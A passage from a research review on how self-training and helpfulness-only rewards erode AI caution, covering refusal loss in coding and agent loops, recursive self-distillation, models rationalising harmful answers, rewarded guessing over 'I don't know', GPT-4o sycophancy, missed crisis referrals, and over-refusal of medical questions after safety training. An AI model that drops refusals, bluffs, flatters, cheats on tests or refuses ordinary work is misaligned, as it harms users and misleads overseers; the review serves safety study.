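So helpfulness scoring can't be the whole cause, and coding is not reliably safe. Forgetting is a better explanation, because few prompts in these runs gave the model reason to express a view about America. But cheese probably came up no more often, and the model kept that preference. The study doesn't explain why the same training affected the two preferences so differently, even though both came from the same document and were taught by the same method.

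## Do refusals erode when a model trains on its own outputs and nobody scores safety?

Refusals eroded in most of the self-training loops that researchers have checked, with losses ranging from a few percentage points to nearly all of a model's refusals. These loops trained models to code, operate a computer, or imitate their own outputs. None used a judge with a helpfulness-only rubric, so they show what self-training can do to refusals when safety isn't scored, but only indirectly what such a rubric would add.

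### Models that set themselves coding tasks

In Absolute Zero, a training method from 2025, one model writes small programming tasks and then solves them, with no outside data. Running the code in Python shows whether a solution is correct. The model earns rewards for correct solutions and for proposing tasks it can learn from. The reward does not measure safety, and the tasks contain nothing openly harmful.

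In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The models received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. The two coding models also received the 160 malware requests in RedCode-Gen.

| Starting model | HarmBench: safe | HEx-PHI: safe | SALAD-Bench: safe | RedCode-Gen: refused |
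|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Base 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All fourteen scores fell. The drops on HarmBench are small, so chance could explain part of any one of them, but SALAD-Bench is about fifty times larger, and scores on it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points.

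The malware requests show by far the largest loss. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 before training and one afterwards. These requests look the most like the training tasks, so a habit of answering every programming request with code would easily carry over to them. RedCode-Gen's score also counts only clear refusals, whereas HEx-PHI counts a response as safe unless it gets the worst of five grades. A model that only became better at carrying out instructions could therefore lose points on HEx-PHI without refusing any less often.

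None of these models was very cautious to begin with. Two started as base models, trained mainly to continue text and with little safety training, and they already gave unsafe responses to over a third of the HarmBench requests. The coding models started only slightly safer. Shao and colleagues also tested a chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, after training on planning tasks in environments generated by language models. Its score on a safety test for agents also fell.

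To track the decline, the team ran Absolute Zero training on the 7B models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. Safety trended downwards during training, which they describe as gradual and cumulative. A later round of safety training raised the 7B base model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

The same paper covers SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate ordinary software. A separate tutor model gives it exercises that get harder as it improves, and training focuses on the steps where it failed. The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, but the trained one carried them out. In one case it began editing a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media.

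On a set of 140 test cases, the rate at which SEAgent completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. On phishing websites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though each category has only about a dozen cases. Judging by the percentages, different numbers of cases were counted before and after, so the size of the rise is approximate.

### Fewer refusals with the same weights

An agent can also come to refuse less often without any training. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on software bugs for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. The model refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen's malware requests beforehand and 54.4% with those strategies in its prompt.

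Refusals dropped from 159 to 87 of the 160 requests, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The remaining 40 responses were neither, presumably because the code was incomplete or irrelevant. An instruction to treat the memories as reference material brought refusals back up only to 107 (66.9%).

A test with unrelated text of the same length would help show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long prompt about coding would have. Either way, the refusals should return once somebody clears the memory, because the weights never changed. Retraining is harder to undo unless the developer has kept the old weights.

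Another experiment in the paper is closer to a helpfulness-only judge. AFlow is a program that searches for the arrangement of model calls that solves the most coding problems. Starting from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it found a workflow that generates three solutions and has the model choose among them. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could pick a more detailed solution over a safer one. In their example, it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

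A rough calculation suggests how strong this preference was. If each of the three attempts refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the choosing step always took an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time. Real refusals cluster on particular requests, which would raise that figure, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed. Nobody told the model to avoid refusals. Choosing the best of three coding solutions was apparently enough to reduce them, and a self-training loop would then train the model on such choices.

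### A model that copies itself

The largest losses come from an experiment with no reward and no judge. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a method that developers use to build the effect of a prompt into a model's weights.

In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the request plus some extra text, such as an instruction or a comment, and the student sees only the request. Training then adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each next token move towards the teacher's. When the teacher writes the answers, training minimises:

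loss = sum over the answer's tokens of KL(model with the extra text ‖ model without it)

In another version, the student writes the answers and the teacher only supplies the probabilities that the student learns to match. Both versions become recursive when the updated student serves as the next teacher. Any shift that the extra text causes can then add to earlier shifts.

The training set had 20 harmful requests, such as one asking how to trick people into giving up their passwords. Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, two open models, refused or safely answered all of them at the start. The extra text was a fixed cue, such as the word "Excellent". When the researchers added this cue to the original models' prompts, compliance with harmful requests stayed level or fell, so the cue was not a jailbreak.

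After recursive training with "Excellent" and teacher-written answers, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Rewards for harmful answers produce about as large a change. With student-written answers, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57% for the two models. The cue "I like Owls" also raised compliance, to as high as 89% for Phi-4.

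For each setting, the team reported the training stage with the highest combined harmfulness scores on held-out questions from SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, excluding models that gave broken or meaningless text more than 5% of the time. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary point would probably see a smaller rise. But the peaks came early. With teacher-written answers and "Excellent", Phi-4 peaked after 80 updates and Qwen3 after 120, with one answer per update.

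Several controls narrow down the cause:

- The cue "Do not help with my request" left compliance about level or lowered it, even though the team picked its reported stage in the same way. Picking the worst stage therefore can't explain the whole effect.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the first teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance.
- Compliance also failed to rise when the original model stayed the teacher throughout. The damage needed a teacher that changed along with the student.
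- Randomly chosen harmless prompts did no damage, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues base this on preliminary exploration. Harmless prompts that they had picked for their likely effect on safety did raise compliance.

Mixing a few harmful prompts with harmless ones was usually enough to erode refusals. With 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones, training on teacher-written answers raised compliance to 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4. One exception was Qwen3 trained on student-written answers, where compliance fell to 14%, well below where it started. That run shows that drift can also make a model more cautious outside the training requests. The fact that a model that refuses every training request can drift only towards answering them therefore does not fully explain the results.

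The team also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, played by Qwen3 8B. When the student wrote the answers, this user praised them, including refusals, and Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the teacher wrote the answers, the user stated a preference beforehand, such as wanting clear and useful explanations, and compliance reached as much as 64%. The team instructed the simulated users to welcome refusals and never press for an exception. But the praising user had to say something positive about every answer, so it also praised harmful answers once they began to appear.

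Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer only a partial hypothesis for why a word like "Excellent" has this effect. They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities and that repetition amplifies the shift. In their measurements, the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins. This explains how a small shift could have a large effect, but not why these cues shift the model towards compliance.

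Scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not drop, so routine capability tests would not have detected the change. The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, from a slight fall in compliance at 0.6 billion parameters to a rise of 64 points at 32 billion.

### Where traits faded or safety held

Roe and colleagues found much less change when they trained models only to imitate text, with no reward. They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and hopelessness, and had it write text. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that text, had the copy write the next batch, and repeated the process with a new copy each cycle, so that only the text carried over.

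The traits mostly faded or held steady. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score, out of 100, rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later. Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials that trained on documents. Growth was also rare in chat training, and seldom repeatable. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples but nearly vanished with 26. When the team repeated runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds, superstitious optimism grew again in none of ten attempts and sycophancy in five of ten. Strong growth also tended to ruin the text, and the most superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

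None of the seven traits was refusal, and the result is less reassuring for refusals than for an unwanted trait like misanthropy, because the concern with refusals is that they will fade. The design also protected whatever caution the original model had, because every cycle began with a fresh copy of that model.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that safety can hold. The researchers studied Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct mathematics or working code. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the models stayed as safe as before or became safer.

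Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into patterns. Each pattern has a chance g of earning the reward, a chance s of being safe and, as in the odds formula, a multiplier w = exp(g/β). They then prove that:

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

Both quantities on the right are averages under the reference model. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

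A helpfulness-only rubric breaks that condition on harmful requests, because the safe response scores badly. With compliance at 1% and a reward gap equal to β, the bound allows safety to fall by 1.7 points, which exactly matches the rise in compliance from 1% to 2.7% that the odds formula gives for one round.

The theorem is less reassuring than it seems when training includes no harmful prompts, because it describes the best policy for each prompt separately. A prompt with no reward therefore keeps its old responses by construction. The theorem doesn't account for generalisation or forgetting. The experiments are better evidence here, and they favour Cho and colleagues' conclusion for the models tested.

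### What could reconcile these results

The experiments differ most clearly in whether changes can build up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw compliance rise when the teacher changed with the student, but not when the teacher stayed fixed. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, traits likewise grew mainly when each round continued from the previous round's model. Absolute Zero and self-rewarding loops also carry their weights forward from step to step. In this respect, the experiments with large changes are the better guide to a self-rewarding loop.

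Changes also accumulate only if training keeps pushing the model in the same direction each round. Imitation alone doesn't do this, and imperfect copying tends to make a trait fade. Preference training and the cue in self-distillation both supply a consistent direction, and a helpfulness-only rubric would too, provided that the training set includes harmful requests.

That suggests the prompts are also part of the explanation. Self-distillation did heavy damage when it used harmful prompts and apparently none when it used random harmless ones. Absolute Zero used no harmful prompts, and its losses were mostly modest except on malware requests, which resemble its training tasks.

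The strength of the original refusals probably matters less than one might hope. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had been trained on harmless mathematics, science or code to reason step by step. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's requests. Afterwards, they did so for between 60% and 95%. Most of these models did not go through repeated self-training, but the results show that training on harmless material can undo well-established refusals in a single stage.

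These models could still recognise harmful requests, and labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked for a classification. In between 20% and 60% of the harmful responses, the model's reasoning included an excuse, for example that a user asking how to steal customers' card details might be a security professional testing defences. Unlike the models that learned to argue around a constitution, these models had never been rewarded for a harmful answer. Yong and Bach searched only one training set for such excuses and found none.

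This result is harder to reconcile with that of Cho and colleagues, who also studied mathematics and code. The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Many of Yong and Bach's models learned by imitating worked reasoning, while Cho and colleagues credit reinforcement learning on checkable answers with preserving safety. But Yong and Bach found the same problem in models trained only with reinforcement learning, so the method can't fully explain it. The tests also differed. Yong and Bach cut the reasoning off at 500 tokens and applied a strict standard, counting an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or more on a five-point scale. Running both groups of models through the same tests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests.

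### Self-rewarding rounds with refusals measured

A literature search found no study that runs several self-rewarding rounds under a helpfulness-only rubric and measures refusals after each round. The follow-ups to Yuan and colleagues' experiments that came closest to this design did not measure refusals.

One of these is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, Berkeley and New York University. It used the same five-point rubric and ran four rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous model. It would have been a good test of whether refusals erode, because it began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with safety training. In each round the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Yuan and colleagues' pool, and scored every response up to eleven times. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The other main tests, Arena-Hard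 and MT-Bench, also measure answer quality.

In the first two rounds, the model also compared pairs of its own judgements and learned to prefer the one that applied the rubric more accurately, which could affect refusals. Suppose one judgement gives a refusal of a dangerous request 4 points, out of caution left over from safety training, and another gives it 1 point because the refusal doesn't address the question. The second is more accurate under this rubric, so this step would train the judge to drop caution that the rubric doesn't reward.

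To discourage long answers, the method also chooses the shortest of the responses with similarly high scores and rejects the longest of those with similarly low scores. When all the responses are refusals of about equal merit, training would therefore favour the shortest, whereas the original loop tends to favour the most forthcoming, even if both used the same rubric.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did track refusals from round to round, but with a different reward. The researchers ran three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems, and kept answers that were correct or that matched the majority of the model's attempts. Refusals seemed to fall by ten points, but they concluded that their test was too small to support the finding and listed the drop among seven measurement errors. With only ten prompts, for example, one changed response moves the rate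 by ten points. The study therefore doesn't establish whether refusals fell or held steady.

Xu and colleagues also found that a model's results can change without any training. They ran the same 200 mathematics problems through a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, and 7.5% of the verdicts flipped between right and wrong, mainly because of how servers process requests in batches. Shao and colleagues took one response per prompt at that same setting on most of their tests, so individual points on their ten-step curve may be noisy, but this kind of noise would not lower all fourteen scores in their table.

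Erosion would be especially hard to measure in the early rounds of a self-rewarding loop. If compliance starts at 1% and rises to 2.7% after one round, as in the odds formula, the model would go from about 4 harmful answers to about 12 on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. On a ten-prompt test, it would most likely give no harmful answers either time.

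## What happens to hedging, warnings and "I don't know"?

A helpfulness-only rubric can weaken milder forms of caution, such as warnings and admissions of uncertainty, in almost any training run, even if no prompt is harmful. A developer can filter out harmful requests, but can hardly filter out every question the model is unsure about. On any hard question, the rubric may reward a confident guess over an honest "I don't know". On many questions about health or money, it may also favor an answer that leaves out a warning.

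### When guessing beats abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by writing it down and nothing by leaving it blank, so guessing is always the better strategy. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

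Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is how confident the model should be before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90%, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

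Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the public benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

The same incentive to guess exists when the score is a training reward, and a helpfulness-only rubric strengthens it. In the exam, a student with no chance of being right gains nothing by guessing. But under the five-point rubric of Yuan and colleagues, which has no criterion for truth, a fluent wrong answer can earn 4 or 5 points, while "I don't know" earns 0 or 1. Guessing then earns a higher reward even on questions the model always gets wrong.

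A penalty for mistakes helps only to the extent that the judge catches them. Suppose a mistake loses 3 points if the judge catches it and earns 1 point otherwise. If the judge misses half of the mistakes, a wrong answer loses 1 point on average, and guessing raises the expected score of any model that is more than 50% sure, compared with 75% if the judge caught every mistake. If the judge misses three quarters, wrong answers lose nothing on average and the penalty has no effect. In the school mathematics experiments of *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a separate judge accepted up to 64% of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to persuade its own judge. At that rate, the confidence threshold for guessing would fall to about 31%.

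### Training on problems that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the exam-style reward affects abstention. They used PPO to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems that all had answers. A correct answer scored 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both scored 0.

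The researchers then tested the models on questions with no answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 246 altered competition problems and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less. None of the models was good at abstaining before training, so the low final rates partly reflect low starting points.

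In one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks which number is missing, but doesn't say where the list starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

This training scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer and lower than a right one. Every training problem had an answer, so the models must have carried the habit of always answering over to the test questions. A mathematics problem with one fact missing looks almost exactly like the training problems, much as malware requests resembled the training tasks of the Absolute Zero coding models. The loss on factual questions is harder to explain by resemblance, and suggests that the habit spread quite widely.

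To try to fix this, the researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini make some training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded the models for answering those with "I don't know". The table compares standard training with training in which these problems replaced 10% of the set. GSM8K tests ordinary school mathematics.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems: abstained | Unanswerable factual questions: abstained | GSM8K: correct |
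|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

A small share of suitable problems raised abstention far above its starting level in the three larger models. The smallest model needed a 30% share, and a 1% share had little effect on any model. Accuracy fell more on difficult problems. On 40 problems from a 2023 contest, the 10% mixture lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points. When half of the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

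Some of the new abstention is probably misplaced. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed, for instance because the problem still had an answer. The training would then have rewarded some models for giving up on problems they could solve. The factual test also contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the model that reached 99% could still answer easy factual questions. As with refusals, only a test with both answerable and unanswerable questions would settle this.

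The scoring also gave credit only when the final answer was the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing fact and then offered a conditional answer got none. Many users would prefer that reply to a bare "I don't know".

### Kimi K2's rubric for its own answers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a self-judging loop that the Chinese company Moonshot used to train a commercial model. Kimi K2 writes several responses to a general request. The same model, acting as critic, then compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and its rankings supply the reward. Moonshot first trained the model to judge responses using preference data.

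The report prints three core criteria:

- Clarity and relevance. The response should be succinct and address what the user wants. If the user expects a choice, it should offer a single, well-defined answer.
- Conversational fluency and engagement. The response should keep the dialogue flowing, adapt its tone and use follow-up questions judiciously.
- Objective and grounded interaction. The response should stay on the substance of the request, without flattery or commentary on the conversation itself.

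Two further rules are meant to stop the model from gaming the critic. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is good.

Moonshot lists factuality and safety among the aims of this method, but none of the published criteria concerns truth or harm. Other parts of the training cover these, with one judge that checks whether the material given to the model supports its claims and another, with its own rubric, for safety prompts. Kimi K2 therefore wasn't trained only on helpfulness, but it is still a good example of how such a rubric treats uncertainty in everyday requests.

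Moonshot warns that its rubric may favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. Direct, decisive answers score well, which can discourage responses that set out several views. The rules also penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong", on the grounds that they are often uninformative or just for show. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty.

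Neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging, so either Moonshot applied a rule it didn't publish, or the critic applied the ban on self-assessment to expressions of doubt as well. If the critic did this, a rubric's wording can remove a kind of caution that nobody meant to remove. A judge could easily treat a sentence about why an answer is reliable the same way as one about why it might not be, since both are comments on the answer.

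Moonshot also updated the critic throughout training, using tasks whose answers a program can check. This should make the critic better at detecting mistakes and so reduce the reward for bluffing. It probably doesn't also teach the critic to reward "I don't know", because a task that rewards only correct answers gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score.

The report doesn't compare hedging before and after this training, so the size of the effect is unknown. On one test, only 1.1% of the model's summaries of supplied documents contained made-up content, but keeping to a document is a different skill from admitting ignorance when there is no document. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the report gives only the share of correct answers (31.0%). Without knowing how the remaining 69% divides into mistakes and abstentions, readers can't tell whether the model bluffs.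 Moonshot suggested that future versions of the rubric might handle uncertainty with more nuance.

### Adding users' approval to the reward

Developers can also make a model less cautious by adding to its reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. These are failures of caution in a broad sense, because a model that always agrees won't warn a user that a plan is dangerous. Most of the helpful-only models that Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tested had a related fault, supporting users who expressed delusions.

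OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

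A weighted sum can start to favor agreeable replies over candid ones even if nobody removes a criterion. Suppose the older signals score a candid reply 1 point higher than an agreeable one, and user ratings score it 1 point lower. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.6 points. At 60%, it trails by 0.2. The real weights are not public, and these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

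It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings were to blame, because the update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote more generally that trying to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects".

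The failure of the tests before release is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that training had rewarded, so a model trained to win approval would probably do well in it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

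The OpenAI episode involved human approval rather than an AI judge with a rubric, and the two can differ. Pasch found that users were much harsher than AI judges towards refusals on ethical grounds, so a reward based on users' reactions may well push harder against caution. Kimi K2's rubric explicitly penalizes flattery. A helpfulness-only rubric can therefore prevent flattery, which was one of OpenAI's problems, while still discouraging the model from expressing doubt.

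### Referrals and disclaimers in a crisis

Some of the most important caution involves adding something to an answer, such as the number of a crisis line. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 leading models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a rubric and a clinician revised it. A panel of three AI judges checks the tested model's final reply against that rubric.

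The models were good at avoiding harm but less good at taking active steps. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for harmlessness and 98.2% for not moralising, but 70.3% for directing the user to help and 46.0% for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that a clinician specified for getting the person help.

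Missing one step is different from offering no help, so that figure sounds worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and the remaining 5.5% offered none. In 77%, the model named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, the conversations that offered no help make up about 2% of all those in which a model recognised the crisis.

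Disclaimers were much rarer than referrals. The median model met 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria, and 22 of the 25 models scored between 5.4% and 10.9%. One model reached 84.6%, so current models can produce disclaimers. It is less clear that they should, since every rubric has a disclaimer criterion because the drafting instructions asked for one, and the clinicians agreed only weakly about whether replies met it (a kappa of 0.274). A single round of tests also can't establish whether disclaimers have become rarer over time.

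Earlier tests suggest that referrals improve when developers work on them. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which general-purpose models failed to direct simulated teenagers to suitable help in about 25% of conversations. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly after companies focused on them, but that chatbots still missed warning signs of common conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce also found progress in August 2026.

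We would expect this unevenness if models keep the kinds of caution that somebody scores and lose the rest. But none of these tests shows that the training reward caused it. Developers may have improved the responses with new instructions or with filters outside the model, and a model that gives no referral may never have learned to give one, rather than having lost the behavior in training. The tests also compare finished products, whose training differs in many undisclosed ways.

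One experiment by Rein and colleagues bears more directly on self-training. They took replies in which a model had missed a criterion and paired each with a reply that met it. They then asked the same model which was the better message to send, without mentioning the criterion or saying which reply was its own. In a second condition, they disclosed the criterion and asked which reply met it. The experiment covered 22 models and 3,922 missed criteria.

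In 85% of the misses, weighted by importance, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what to look for, but did not consider it the better message when asked without seeing the criterion. In only 4.1%, the model could not tell the replies apart even when shown the criterion. Models also often defended the omission. For missed steps towards getting help, 39.4% of their explanations explicitly endorsed leaving the step out.

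The models rejected the alternative reply partly for reasons other than its completeness. When the researchers used another model's reply as the alternative, the judging model preferred it in 34.0% of cases, up from 10.4%. Length also had some influence, although models still chose their own reply in 92.8% of pairs matched for length. Even so, most of the models preferred the less complete reply most of the time.

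In a self-rewarding loop, that preference would supply the reward. A model that judged its own crisis replies with a rubric that doesn't mention referrals would often choose the reply without a referral, and training would make such replies more common. This is an inference, because Rein and colleagues did not train any model on these choices, and their blind question used no rubric. A rubric that rewards coverage might favour referrals, since they add relevant content. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to meet more of the clinicians' criteria, and the model with the highest overall score also wrote the longest replies.

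## Which safety criteria work when they are written into the rubric?

The criteria with the best results so far describe what a good response to a particular request should contain. Criteria that only reward or penalise refusing tend to produce models that refuse too much or too little. How training combines the safety and helpfulness scores also matters, because if they are simply added, an unsafe answer that is helpful enough can outscore a safe one.

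### The same conversations under two rewards

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the criteria make a difference when the conversations stay the same. A language model wrote difficult conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tests one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and planning for what could go wrong, and has its own criteria.

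In one example, a user writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. Jagadeesh and colleagues' criteria for this case require a clear retraction, no invented citations, a measured summary of the evidence, and only claims that the user can check. An honest "I can't verify that" meets the first criterion and makes the others easier to meet. The same answer would earn at most one point under the five-point rubric for self-rewarding models.

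The researchers trained a baseline model on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For a trait-trained model, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. They also trained a control model with the same conversations, but there they rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. All three models were trained with the same amount of compute.

On ten representative tests of alignment, health and mental health, the trait-trained model did significantly better than the baseline on seven, and the control on none. On a wider set of 53 tests, the trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44, significantly on 30 of them, and was significantly worse on 3. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It also scored at least as well on science, mathematics and coding.

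The trait criteria were specific to each conversation, while the helpfulness reward was generic. A model may learn more from specific criteria, whatever their subject. A control with equally specific criteria for helpfulness would help separate the effect of specificity from the effect of subject. A few of the fifteen traits also concern usefulness, such as packing practical value into a short answer, so the rubric was not purely about safety.

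The control suggests that if the reward covers only helpfulness, a model learns little about handling difficult situations from seeing them in training. It doesn't show that such a reward reduces existing caution, because the control didn't get clearly worse and the paper doesn't report how often the control refused.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were significant. Developers may therefore not need a separate criterion for every possible harm.

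This seems to conflict with the experiment in which gpt-oss-20b still answered altered harmful requests despite being rewarded for following its constitution on most prompts. But in that experiment, a competing reward favored the harmful answers, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that its training included one. Safety criteria can plausibly spread to prompts where no reward opposes them and still fail where harmful answers are directly rewarded.

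### How much of the gain was refusal?

A model can do well on many safety tests just by refusing more. The trait-trained model did refuse more than the baseline, both on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday chat (2.7% against 1.5%).

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on the prompts that neither model refused. The table shows some of the results, scored from 0 to 1.

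| Test | Baseline refused | Trait-trained model refused | Score change where neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the model | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Covert pursuit of other goals | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | +0.078 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |

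Scores rose on 19 of 20 tests by this measure, with an average gain of 0.110, so refusals can't explain the whole improvement. But much of that average comes from seven tests that measure the same traits the training rewarded. Scores rose by an average of 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other thirteen. For covert pursuit of other goals and compliance with the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), the gain nearly disappears when refusals are excluded.

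Many of the additional refusals may have been appropriate, since these tests often invite bad behaviour. The refusals of medical questions are more worrying, because they rose about twelvefold and OpenAI did not report how many of the refused questions had a safe answer. The doubling in everyday chat also hints at some over-refusal. An increase of 1.2 percentage points is small but would affect many conversations in a product as widely used as ChatGPT.

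### Adding, multiplying or setting a limit

Once a rubric covers both helpfulness and safety, the developer has to turn the two scores into one reward. Suppose the judge gives three responses to a harmful request these scores, from 0 to 1:

- A full harmful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.
- A refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.
- A safe partial answer, which explains the subject in general terms but leaves out the dangerous details, scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

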